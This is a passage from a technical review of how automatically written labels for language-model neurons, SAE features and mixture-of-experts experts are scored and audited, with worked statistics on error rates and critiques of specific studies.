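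They swapped groups of neurons rather than single ones. They used the labels and their scores to rank a layer's neurons by how likely each was to represent the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to the whole layer. They compared these groups with random groups of the same size, and with groups chosen for firing on the concept's tokens but not on the other tokens in the test prompts.

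On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as random neurons. They did better only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than the neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, so the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but choosing by label mostly missed them.

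The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labels, because the activation-based method picked its neurons using the test prompts. Some concepts were also too rare for a fair test. About 0.1% of labels concern plurals, which is around six neurons in an average layer of 6,400. The smallest group had 64 neurons, so most neurons in that group probably had labels about something else. But rarity can't explain the poor result for verbs, which 9% of the labels mention.

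### Intervening on features

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the output as predicted. Individual neurons may be the wrong unit to test, and Huang and colleagues suggest looking beyond them. If several hundred neurons jointly represent the year, replacing one leaves the others in place, so the model gives the same answer even if the neuron's label is correct. The failed swaps are evidence against using the labels to choose which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of which inputs activate the neurons.

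SAE features are an obvious alternative, and Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test labels for their effects. The subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then estimates how probable the label is as a description of what the text contains more of. With z as the label, the score is

S = average log P(z | text with the feature amplified) − average log P(z | ordinary text).

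If the label is typically three times as probable after the amplified text, S is log 3, or about 1.1. A label unrelated to the effect should score about zero.

The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature, because a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat one word, and any feature is then easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by how much the intervention changed the model's next-token predictions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and adjusted the intervention on each feature until this change reached a set value. They used 30 prompts per feature for scoring and another 10 for writing the label. Each prompt ended at the first token on which the feature fired, and the model then generated at most eight more tokens.

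Features of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a random one, and real labels scored higher than shuffled ones. Scores were also higher in later layers. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma-2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the texts on which it fired. Its detection score was only 0.6, so a researcher who filtered features by detection alone would have discarded it.

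The explainer wrote these labels from the tokens that the intervention made more likely, not from texts that activate the feature. The scores therefore show that a language model can describe a feature's effects once it has seen some of them, but not whether an ordinary label, like those Neuronpedia stores, would have predicted those effects.

### Labels written from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested ordinary labels directly and compared them with two kinds of output-centred label, which an explainer writes from what the feature does to the output. VocabProj uses the feature's direction v and computes a value for every token in the vocabulary:

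w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before that. The explainer sees the 50 tokens with the highest values and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short random texts, and the explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but it assumes that the feature acts directly on the output. TokenChange measures the effect, including any change that later layers make.

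For the output test, the model generated 12 short texts with the feature amplified and 12 with each of two random features amplified. A judge, GPT-4o mini, read the label and picked the set of texts that best matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best pass rates were about 66% for features of the model's running state and 45–50% for units in the MLP layers, the blocks that contain the neurons. Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about half of the running-state features and about a fifth of the MLP units.

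Ordinary labels did better on the input test, and output-centred labels generally did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining the methods usually improved both results. For Gemma-2, the gain over the best single method was 6–10 points. On the output test, the simplest combination, listing the separate labels one after another, worked best. Having a language model merge them into one summary worked worse, which supports the earlier advice to keep the two labels separate.

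Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared the ordinary and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the ordinary one, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. So for more than half of these features, a user who saw only one label would have missed something.

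The output test draws its alternatives from random features, so a label only has to be roughly about the right subject to pass. A label about competition might easily pass when the feature actually promotes "war", because the other two sets of texts are unrelated. Using texts from a feature with similar effects would make the test harder. The test also holds the feature at a high value on every token, which may never happen in ordinary text. An interchange intervention avoids this because it uses an activation that the model produced itself.

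Output-centred labels also helped find inputs for "dead" features, which hadn't fired on any text in Neuronpedia's sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried up to 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 such features. They activated 62% of the features of the running state and 9% of the MLP features. But 73% of the successes came from prompts containing only a start-of-text marker and one other token, and sentences written from the labels activated only 70 features. Many of these features can therefore fire, but the results are weak evidence that the labels describe when they would fire on real text.

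A more recent result is more favourable to labels about inputs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features of Gemma-2 9B with tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got the label "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches on each forum and amplified those features. A language model then graded whether the output followed instructions, read fluently and included the labelled concept. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, and much better than 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels.

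Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered features by their expected effect on the output, but removing this filter made only a modest difference. So a label based on activations can predict a feature's effect quite well, at least for carefully chosen features. The choice of features may matter as much as the labels, because the selected features also steered better than random ones with their original Neuronpedia labels. Results for the 50 best matches out of 131,000 features are weak evidence about the rest.

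### When the texts change

All tests of inputs depend on which texts are searched for activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) give the standard warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of Google's early language model. They took neuron 221 in the last layer and found the sentences that activated it most in each of several text collections. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

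To see how common this was, they judged whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But across four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. A researcher using only one collection would have found a convincing label for most neurons, but would often have found a different label using another collection.

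Sets of the top ten sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations had patterns just as often as sets for a neuron (82%). A shared theme among the top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the unit represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection of text also covers only a narrow part of the language.

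Part of the illusion may come from ranking each collection separately. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of the pairs of collections. In the other pairs, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron less than every top-ten sentence from the other. Ranking all the texts together would show which pattern activates the neuron most strongly and which appears only when nothing stronger is available.

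The problem still occurs outside BERT, which is an older model whose neurons aren't SAE features. A 2026 example is the feature from the previous section, which has one label about bacteria and another about computer viruses.

### The same sentence in two scripts

Text collections differ in subject, style and much else, so it is hard to say why a label fails on a new one. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, changed only the script. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. If a feature represents the meaning of a sentence, it should respond to both versions.

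Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian and had a language model write paraphrases. Native speakers checked and corrected the paraphrases. Karne then selected features of Gemma-3 27B that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, which differ in language, script and wording. A language model removed features whose Neuronpedia labels were about form or language instead of content. The table shows how often the remaining features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

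| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the English paraphrases, averaged over the two scripts. They missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). A user could not tell from one feature's label, "Olympic athletes", that the feature fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

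Several controls support the difference between the scripts. On unrelated sentences of similar length, the features did not fire 77–96% of the time, so they weren't firing on everything. The ratio was almost the same with labels from another explainer and was above 1 for every group of topics. Paraphrasing the Serbian sentences changed the miss rates by only 1 to 3 points.

The fourfold figure is less secure. Karne selected features because they fired on the English original, and the English paraphrase shares many words with it. A feature that fired partly because of one of those words will often fire on the paraphrase too. The Serbian sentences don't share those words, so the measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, and Karne treats these magnitudes as upper bounds. The Serbian miss rate in layer 53 is only about twice the rate for the Russian originals. The ratio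 between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to select features.

Karne also recorded activations only on the last token of each sentence, so a feature that fires on the Serbian word for "skier" but not at the end of the sentence counts as a miss. Monitoring every token would have detected it. The results therefore describe what the model still represents at the end of a sentence, and may overstate how often a feature misses the concept altogether.

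Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. Karne also lists a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" that fired on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The sentence isn't about emergency preparedness, so this miss doesn't show that the feature overlooks that concept in Cyrillic text. The activations on the other three versions suggest that the label leaves out part of what activates the feature. Karne made these judgments alone and knew which script each feature had missed, so the percentages are rough.

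The order of the miss rates matches how common each language and script probably is in training data. English makes up 40–45% of recent web pages, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is in Latin script. These differences in frequency are a plausible cause, but the study didn't test it. Cyrillic text also splits into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script. Karne found that this hardly affected how many features the two scripts shared, but didn't report the same check for miss rates.

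Anyone who wants to use a feature labelled "violent content" as a monitor in several languages should translate the test sentences and measure precision and recall in each language, counting activations on every token. Until someone does this, the published label should name the languages of the texts it was based on.

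## Estimating how often confident labels are wrong

Someone who finds a label with a score of 0.9 in a public directory can rarely repeat all the tests in the earlier sections, so it helps to know how often such labels are wrong. The published figures that seem relevant range from 4% to more than half, largely because researchers counted different things and chose their samples differently.

### What counts as confidently wrong

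A label is confidently wrong if it comes with a high score, or without any sign of doubt, but fails an independent check. The check is independent if it uses new texts and doesn't rely on the scorer that gave the high score.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and 600 of the 1,000 score above 0.8, including 120 of the wrong ones. Then 20% of the high-scoring labels are wrong, and 40% of the wrong labels have high scores. A user who reads only high-scoring labels needs the first figure, while someone who wants to use the score as a filter needs the second. An audit has to include some low-scoring labels to estimate the second figure. In this example, the score helps because 45% of low-scoring labels are wrong, compared with 20% of high-scoring ones.

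### How to run the audit

A program should draw the sample at random from all labels that meet the confidence rule, because features chosen for a figure or found through a search are usually clearer than typical ones.

The judges should see the activating examples and write down the pattern they find before reading the label. Someone who reads the label "courtroom testimony" first will probably notice every mention of a judge or witness in the examples and skip the rest. The judges also need material that could refute the label, such as weak activations and near misses.

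Before anyone sees a label, the researcher should define the categories for judging labels and decide which ones count as errors. Useful categories are labels that are too broad, too narrow, unrelated to the unit, or unreadable, and labels that omit an important effect on the output. Units with no pattern need their own category, since no label could have been right.

Judges make mistakes too. Mixing in labels whose truth the researcher already knows, such as those for the short programs described earlier, shows how often. If the judges catch a share d of the wrong labels and reject a share a of the correct ones, then

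true error rate = (observed rate − a) / (d − a).

With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, an observed error rate of 17% corresponds to a true rate of 10%.

Random samples contain few texts that activate a rare unit, so evaluators should oversample texts that activate the unit or seem to fit its label, then correct for this afterwards. Suppose a unit fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, and a model flags 900 others as fitting the label. People read 50 texts from each group and decide that the label fits 40 of the first 50 and 25 of the second. Scaled to the full groups, the label fits 80 activating texts and 450 others, so its precision (the share of fitting texts that activate the unit) is 80/530, or 15%. Without scaling, the estimate would be 40/65, or 62%. People should also read some of the remaining 99,000 texts, because even a small share of fitting texts there would lower the precision further.

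### Fifty labels judged by hand

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne audited the labels that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written, using delphi, for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2 2B. To pass, a label had to cover most of the feature's activations, fit in one or two short sentences, withstand attempts to refute it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed.

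| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| too broad or too narrow | 7 | a long list of tokens that missed a paragraph-break pattern |
| describes inputs when the feature is about output | 7 | a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14 |

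With only 50 labels, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions from small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of labels, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here p = 0.38 and n = 50, so the interval is (0.418 ± 0.140)/1.077, or about 26% to 52%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 360 labels.

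The definition of failure matters as much as the sample size. Someone who cares only whether the labels are true of the inputs would count the first and third rows, for a failure rate of 18% (10% to 31%). Counting only the factually wrong labels gives 4% (1% to 13%).

The first 50 features are not a random sample, but the order of features in an SAE is usually arbitrary, so this probably did little harm. It matters more that Parkhamchuk and Payne knew that all the labels came from delphi and were building an agent to fix its failures, which could have made them strict. They also didn't select labels by score, so 38% is a rate for labels given without a warning, not for high-scoring ones. Some of the failures did score well, such as delphi's label for the feature that anticipates words about applications, which got 85.5% on detection.

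### Why the experts' labels scored lower

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from their agent, delphi and human interpretability researchers. The agent could test hypotheses on new sentences and amplify features, and the researchers could also test prompts and amplify features. The table gives average scores in per cent for the 27 features that all three labelled.

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
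|---|---|---|---|---|
| human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The post's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% and 84% for the machines, but the experts' figure is for detection alone and the machines' figures are averages of three tests. The experts averaged about 68% on the same three tests, but they still had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

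The experts may have written worse labels, or the scorer, also Claude Haiku 4.5, may have been unable to apply careful ones. The first feature in the set supports the second explanation. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, so nearly all the activating texts in the test probably contained that phrase. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date". A careful reader would accept almost the same texts with either label, yet the expert's label scored 59%. The embedding scores also support the second explanation, because the experts nearly matched the machines on the one test in which no language model has to follow the label's wording.

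Other cases are less clear. The label for one expert, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, although it had held up in manual tests. The scorer may have misapplied the label, or the label may be too vague for anyone but its author to apply. Having other people sort the same texts using the label would show which explanation is right.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE's features limits how high labels can score. The "so far" case fits this explanation poorly, because the feature is simple and a short label scored almost perfectly. The best score from any method averaged 92% for features with at least half of their activation on one token, and 77% for features whose activation was most spread out. This is better evidence for a limit, although each group had only five features.

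In the same comparison, a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both delphi and the agent. On one feature, the agent made 45 attempts to reword its label, for a gain of about 2%, without investigating further. Selecting labels by score will favour short phrases that the scorer can apply easily, even where an accurate label needs a qualification.

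### When the reference label is the mistake

Some audits compare new labels with stored ones and count every mismatch as an error in the new label. Li and colleagues checked this assumption for their fine-tuned explainers. They took 100 new labels that a language-model judge had given the lowest score for similarity to the Neuronpedia label, and looked for the cause of each mismatch.

They traced 43.5% of the cases to a stored label that was ambiguous or wrong, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that fire too rarely to describe well. Only 27% were plain mistakes by the explainer (the text gives 27.7%). In one case, the feature fired on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The stored label described computational and algorithmic processes, while the new one correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

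Li and colleagues looked only at features where the two labels completely disagreed, and a wrong stored label is one of the main reasons for such a disagreement. The 43.5% rate of bad labels therefore doesn't apply to Neuronpedia as a whole. The judge's average score was 76 out of 100, so at most 24% of the features tested can have scored zero. If the 100 cases are typical of the zero-scoring features, the bad stored labels found this way affect at most about 10% of all the features tested. The true rate could be higher, because copied errors don't show up as disagreements.

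The judge's verdicts also call for some caution. Li and colleagues report that it agreed with a person on which of two new labels was better 81% of the time, with partial credit for near misses, and 64% of the time when counting only exact agreement.

### Telling a bad label from a bad unit

A label can fail because the explainer missed the pattern or because the unit has none. In the first case the researcher needs a better label, and in the second a better SAE. *FADE* tries to tell these apart with four scores. One is purity, which the section on sorting examples describes. The others are:

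- Clarity: a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score measures how reliably the unit is more active on them than on random texts.
- Responsiveness: the same comparison on real texts, which a language model has rated for how well they fit the label.
- Faithfulness: the researcher changes the unit's activation by various amounts and measures the largest increase in the share of outputs that contain the labelled concept.

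Clarity and responsiveness are both |2P − 1|, where P is the probability that the unit is more active on a fitting text than on a non-fitting one. The printed formula, like McCann's, counts a tie as a failure instead of half a success. A feature that is inactive on every text would therefore have P = 0 and a clarity of 1, though the released software may handle ties correctly.

Suppose the label for the "don't stop" feature is "the word stop", and one in five of the generated sentences contains "don't stop" or "won't stop". The feature fires on those, and its activations on the rest tie with those on the random texts, so P = 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6 and clarity is 0.2. Purity would be high, because the texts with the strongest activations all contain "stop". *FADE* reports a real case like this, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" with the label "belt". Low clarity with high purity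 therefore suggests a label that is too broad but fixable.

Low purity is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the unit responds to several unrelated things or that the label names only one of two patterns that a longer label could cover. The obvious way to tell which is to write a second label and score again.

*FADE* also examined Choi and colleagues' labels for neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a random sample of neurons from one layer, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity. At least for these neurons, a high simulation score did not indicate that the strongest activations fit the label. A likely reason is that Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on labels chosen for high simulation scores.

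Paulo and Belrose's test checks the feature itself, without using a label. A judge sees five short texts, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 SAE features of the small model SmolLM2, human judges found the intruder 64% of the time, or 78% when the other four texts came from the feature's strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30%. If people can find the intruder but a label for the same feature fails, the problem is probably the label.

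This test probably makes features look somewhat more interpretable than they are. The activating texts have their active tokens marked, while the intruder has random tokens marked, so a judge can pick the text whose marks make no sense. Paulo and Belrose also did the judging themselves. But a feature with two clear meanings might fail the test even though a two-part label would describe it well. Detection scores correlated with the human results at only 0.48, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing, so a detection score is a weak guide to whether a feature has a recognisable pattern.

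### Three experts and 16,384 features

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for sorting features by the source of failure. For each feature, the tool shows 20 activating examples, labels from three explainers, and groups of similar phrases from those labels. Three experts used it on an SAE with 16,384 features for Gemma-2 9B. Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

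Kim and colleagues' totals are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the classifier assigned more than 99% of the categories and often disagreed with a more careful review of 233 features. By these totals, 45–51% of the features had a good label, depending on the expert, 43–46% had no coherent pattern, and 5–9% had a pattern that the explainers missed. If the totals were accurate, most of the failures would come from the SAE. Compared with the careful review, however, the classifier's categories had a macro-F1 of only 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

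The hand-sorted features can't replace them, because the tool selected which features to show and favoured ambiguous ones after the first round. The category for features with no pattern may also be too large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it could include features with several meanings and features that are mainly about output. For example, a feature that predicts words about applications could easily look like noise to someone reading only the texts that activate it.

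Kim and colleagues also sorted the features by score thresholds alone, without human judgment. This classed 58% of the features with no pattern as well explained. However, the default threshold for a good label was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that the paper gives as chance for each score. A stricter threshold might have done much better.

One expert read the machine's phrases before the examples. For one feature, this expert searched the examples for the phrase "missing", found few matches, and rejected the labels. On a closer look, the expert found the idea in wording such as "citation omitted" and accepted them. The same expert reversed two other decisions in a similar way, while the two experts who read the examples first showed no such pattern. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion. Three reversals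 by one person are weak evidence, and the final decisions may have been right, but showing the examples first takes no extra work.

The more careful review may have the same weakness. One of the paper's authors settled its categories without seeing the experts' decisions, which is good, but after reading Claude Opus 4.8's choices and the reasons it gave for them.

### Experts tested on the best labels

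Labels for features in a specialist subject should be judged by people who know the subject. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings of medical texts, which are the vectors search systems use to match passages to questions. Five medical experts read the labels for 30 features and predicted whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to.

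This is a good result for those labels, but Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, roughly the top 2.5% of the 2,400 or so features scored in their main setup. Across all the scored features, the language model's predictions correlated with the real activity at only 0.44 on average. Each score came from at most six texts, so some of the top 60 probably got there by luck. With one passage per label, the test can measure how often experts predict correctly from the best labels, but not how many of those labels are wrong. The passages on which a feature didn't fire were not chosen as near misses, so an over-broad label could easily have passed.

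### Why the rates can't be averaged

The table puts these results next to the earlier audit of GPT-2 XL's neurons by Huang and colleagues. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Source | Units | Selection | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 300 neurons, GPT-2 XL | random, from labels scoring at least 0.8 | neuron silent on an input the label names; label misses an input that activates the neuron | 36%; 50% |
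| Parkhamchuk and Payne | 50 SAE features, Gemma-2 2B | first 50 | label fails any of five criteria | 38% (26–52%) |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | same 50 | same | label factually wrong | 4% (1–13%) |
| Li and colleagues | 100 SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B | new label scored zero against the stored one | stored label ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% (34–53%) |
| Kim and colleagues | 16,384 SAE features, Gemma-2 9B | whole SAE, mostly sorted by a classifier | feature not well explained | 49–55% across experts |
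| Paulo and Belrose | 105 SAE features, SmolLM2 | about 26 from each of four layers | people find the intruder less than 30% of the time | about 14% |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 SAE features, medical texts | random, from the 60 top-scoring | experts' averaged prediction wrong for a passage | 10% (3–26%) |

An average of these figures wouldn't describe any set of labels. Some rows count labels, while the first counts inputs and the last counts passages. The row for Paulo and Belrose involves no labels. Choosing top-scoring labels should lower the error rate, while choosing disagreements raises it. Even for the same 50 features, the rate is 4% or 38% depending on the definition.

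A researcher who needs the error rate for a particular set of labels will therefore have to measure it. The careful review in *DECODE* took about eight hours for 233 features, or about two minutes each. At that pace, two judges could each check the same 100 random labels in about seven hours of combined work, and the estimated rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

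## Auditing published labels for experts in mixture-of-experts models

We can apply the checks from the earlier sections to a single published case. Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three language models, about 1,100 experts, and most of the labels scored well. They also released the prompts, labels, scores and test cases, so outsiders can repeat most of the tests with few resources.

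### What counts as an active expert

An expert has no single activation by which to rank texts, because it outputs a long list of numbers for each token. In OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the three models, each expert contains 1,024 neurons, and the router sends every token to 8 of the layer's 64 experts. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where x is the layer's input for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The weight is zero for experts that the router doesn't choose.

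To capture how much a chosen expert adds, Herbst and colleagues measure its activity as its router weight times the size of its output:

activity = gᵢ·‖Eᵢ(x)‖.

The size ‖Eᵢ(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the output's squared entries. An expert with a weight of 0.4 and an output of size 0.5 has an activity of 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 6 has an activity of 0.6. A text's score is the highest activity on any of its tokens.

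This is a sensible measure of how much an expert adds, but it ignores what the expert adds. If an expert has one effect on LaTeX code and a different one on sports reports, both count as activity, and the list of top texts may mix them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, separate such effects by training an SAE on the output of the whole layer. An active feature's activation then splits exactly into one part per expert,

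f = Σ gᵢ·(w · Eᵢ(x)) + b,

where w is the feature's row of the encoder and b is a constant. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contribution to an active feature averaged 51% of the positive total, while the largest router weight averaged only 23%. The router weight is therefore a poor guide to how much an expert contributes to a feature.

### The pipeline and its score

Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token window from each document in the Pile until they had two million tokens, or about 62,500 windows. For each expert, they kept the 40 windows with the highest activity. They gave 20 of these to the explainer, used 10 as positive test examples, and used the last 10 as negative examples for other experts in the same layer.

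Gemini 3 Flash was both the explainer and the scorer. The explainer's prompt marked the tokens that the router had sent to the expert and listed up to five of the most active ones in each window, each with the three vocabulary tokens that the expert most promoted there. The explainer then wrote one hypothesis of 3 to 12 words as the label. The scorer received the label with ten positive and ten negative windows, and classified each window by whether its marked tokens fitted the label. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8, and Qwen3's experts often scored above 0.9.

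An F1 of 0.8 is less demanding than it sounds. If the scorer accepts a share t of the positive windows and a share f of the negative ones, then on a test with equal numbers of each

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f).

A scorer that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, and one that accepts all ten positive windows and five of the ten negative ones gets 0.80. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the expected F1 is also about 0.80, but a single test of 20 windows could easily give anything from 0.62 to 0.98.

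### The splits and the negative examples

The separation of examples is good. The explainer's windows and the test windows come from different documents, so only copied text could connect them.

The test covers much too narrow a range of activity, though. The average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, or 250,000 of the two million, but both the label and its test come from the top 40 windows, about one in 1,600. A high score is therefore weak evidence of what the expert does the rest of the time.

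The negative windows are harder than random text because each one strongly activates another expert in the same layer. A label that fits every expert would do badly, but one that fits many can pass. In layer 4 of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, 20 of the 64 labels begin with "Mid-word" or "Sub-word", and several are almost interchangeable with "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". If a label fits a third of the experts in a layer, it will also fit about a third of the negative windows, and it would still get an F1 of 0.86 from a perfect scorer.

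Herbst and colleagues don't mention removing negative windows on which the expert under test is also strongly active, so some negatives may be false. In OLMoE, each token goes to eight experts, so a token processed by one expert has on average an 11% chance (7 in 63) of also going to any particular other expert. False negatives of this kind would lower the scores of some correct labels.

The scorer gets all 20 windows in one prompt, so it might pick out the ten from the same expert because their marked tokens, or the number of them, are similar. An average expert would receive two to four of a window's 32 tokens, but one test window in the printed prompt has marks on most of its words. Herbst and colleagues don't report a shuffled-label control, or the comparison Chen recommends with rules that don't use the explanation.

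They examined five labels with unusually low scores, and at least four were too narrow. One OLMoE expert was labeled as responding to verbs of achievement and overcoming, such as "defeat". The expert was also active around ordinary verbs like "pull" and "call", so the scorer accepted only one of the ten positive windows. Overly narrow labels are easy to find with this scoring because they can score close to 0, whereas a label broad enough to fit everything still gets 0.67. The shortage of over-broad labels among the failures therefore doesn't show that they are rare.

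### A prompt that expects one role

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in the layers they chose, so there was no selection hypothesis to hide from the explainer. They also blinded the scorer properly, showing it neither the promoted tokens nor the explainer's examples.

The explainer's prompt is the weak point. The explainer has to give "a single, precise hypothesis explaining the computational role" of the expert, and the prompt doesn't offer "several patterns" or "no clear pattern" as answers. The prompt also includes an example answer, in which an expert that activates on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey" is "a named-entity completer". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than specializing in broad subjects or acting as simple token processors. An explainer with this prompt will tend to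 describe any expert as performing a task, so the wording of the labels is poor evidence for that conclusion.

Herbst and colleagues give two reasons to expect one role per expert. They found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers, and the router limits which tokens an expert receives. But an expert with 1,024 neurons, each responding to a single concept, could still cover hundreds of unrelated concepts.

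Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that only some experts are narrow. They collected the SAE features to which each expert contributed most and had GPT-5.5 label them. For one expert in layer 30 of Qwen3, 86.7% of the sampled features were about Java development, compared with 1.9% for features from the other experts. Another expert's features were mainly about exercise and algorithms. With Herbst and colleagues' prompt, the explainer would tend to choose one of these subjects or find a vague phrase for both. Java and exercise are subjects rather than operations, so these results support narrow specialisation more than the idea of "task experts".

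### A specialisation measure without labels

To check that the specialisation wasn't a product of the labelling, Herbst and colleagues also measured it without labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into k clusters according to the numbers that represent each token at the output, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. For each expert, P is the distribution of its promoted tokens over the clusters, and Q is the average distribution for the layer. The specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them,

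S = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of 0 means that the expert matches the layer's average, and 1 means that the two have no clusters in common. For their plots, Herbst and colleagues subtracted the score that a random sample from Q would get. They also computed a version from the tokens that the router sends to each expert.

In the late layers of OLMoE, the scores for promoted tokens rose sharply, especially with 5,000 clusters. For the expert labelled as closing LaTeX brackets, the score was 0.05 with 10 clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. An expert would score 0.35 if about 55% of its promoted tokens came from clusters that the rest of the layer never used, and the other 45% matched the average.

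This is good evidence that late experts promote different tokens from one another, and the explainer's prompt can't have caused the difference. It is weaker evidence that they specialize in tasks rather than broad subjects. Splitting nested clusters into smaller ones can raise the divergence but never lower it, so scores will tend to rise with k for almost any expert that differs from the average, though small drops are possible here because the clusters are not exactly nested. Subtracting the score of a random sample corrects for noise but not for this tendency. The ten large clusters are also not all subjects, since one consists of word stems. Zhuo and colleagues add that the values of k were chosen by hand, so the measure shows which of those values fits an expert best, not the level at which the model divides the work.

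The measure also doesn't show whether an expert has only one role. With 5,000 equally common clusters, an expert that promotes tokens from only one cluster would score 0.999, and an expert that spreads its promoted tokens evenly over ten unrelated clusters would score 0.990. The measure can therefore be used to check whether the explainer invented the specialisation, but not whether the prompt reduced several roles to one.

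### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues then tested whether labels predict an expert's behaviour on new sentences. They picked ten random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 20 test cases from each expert's label, and the researchers checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

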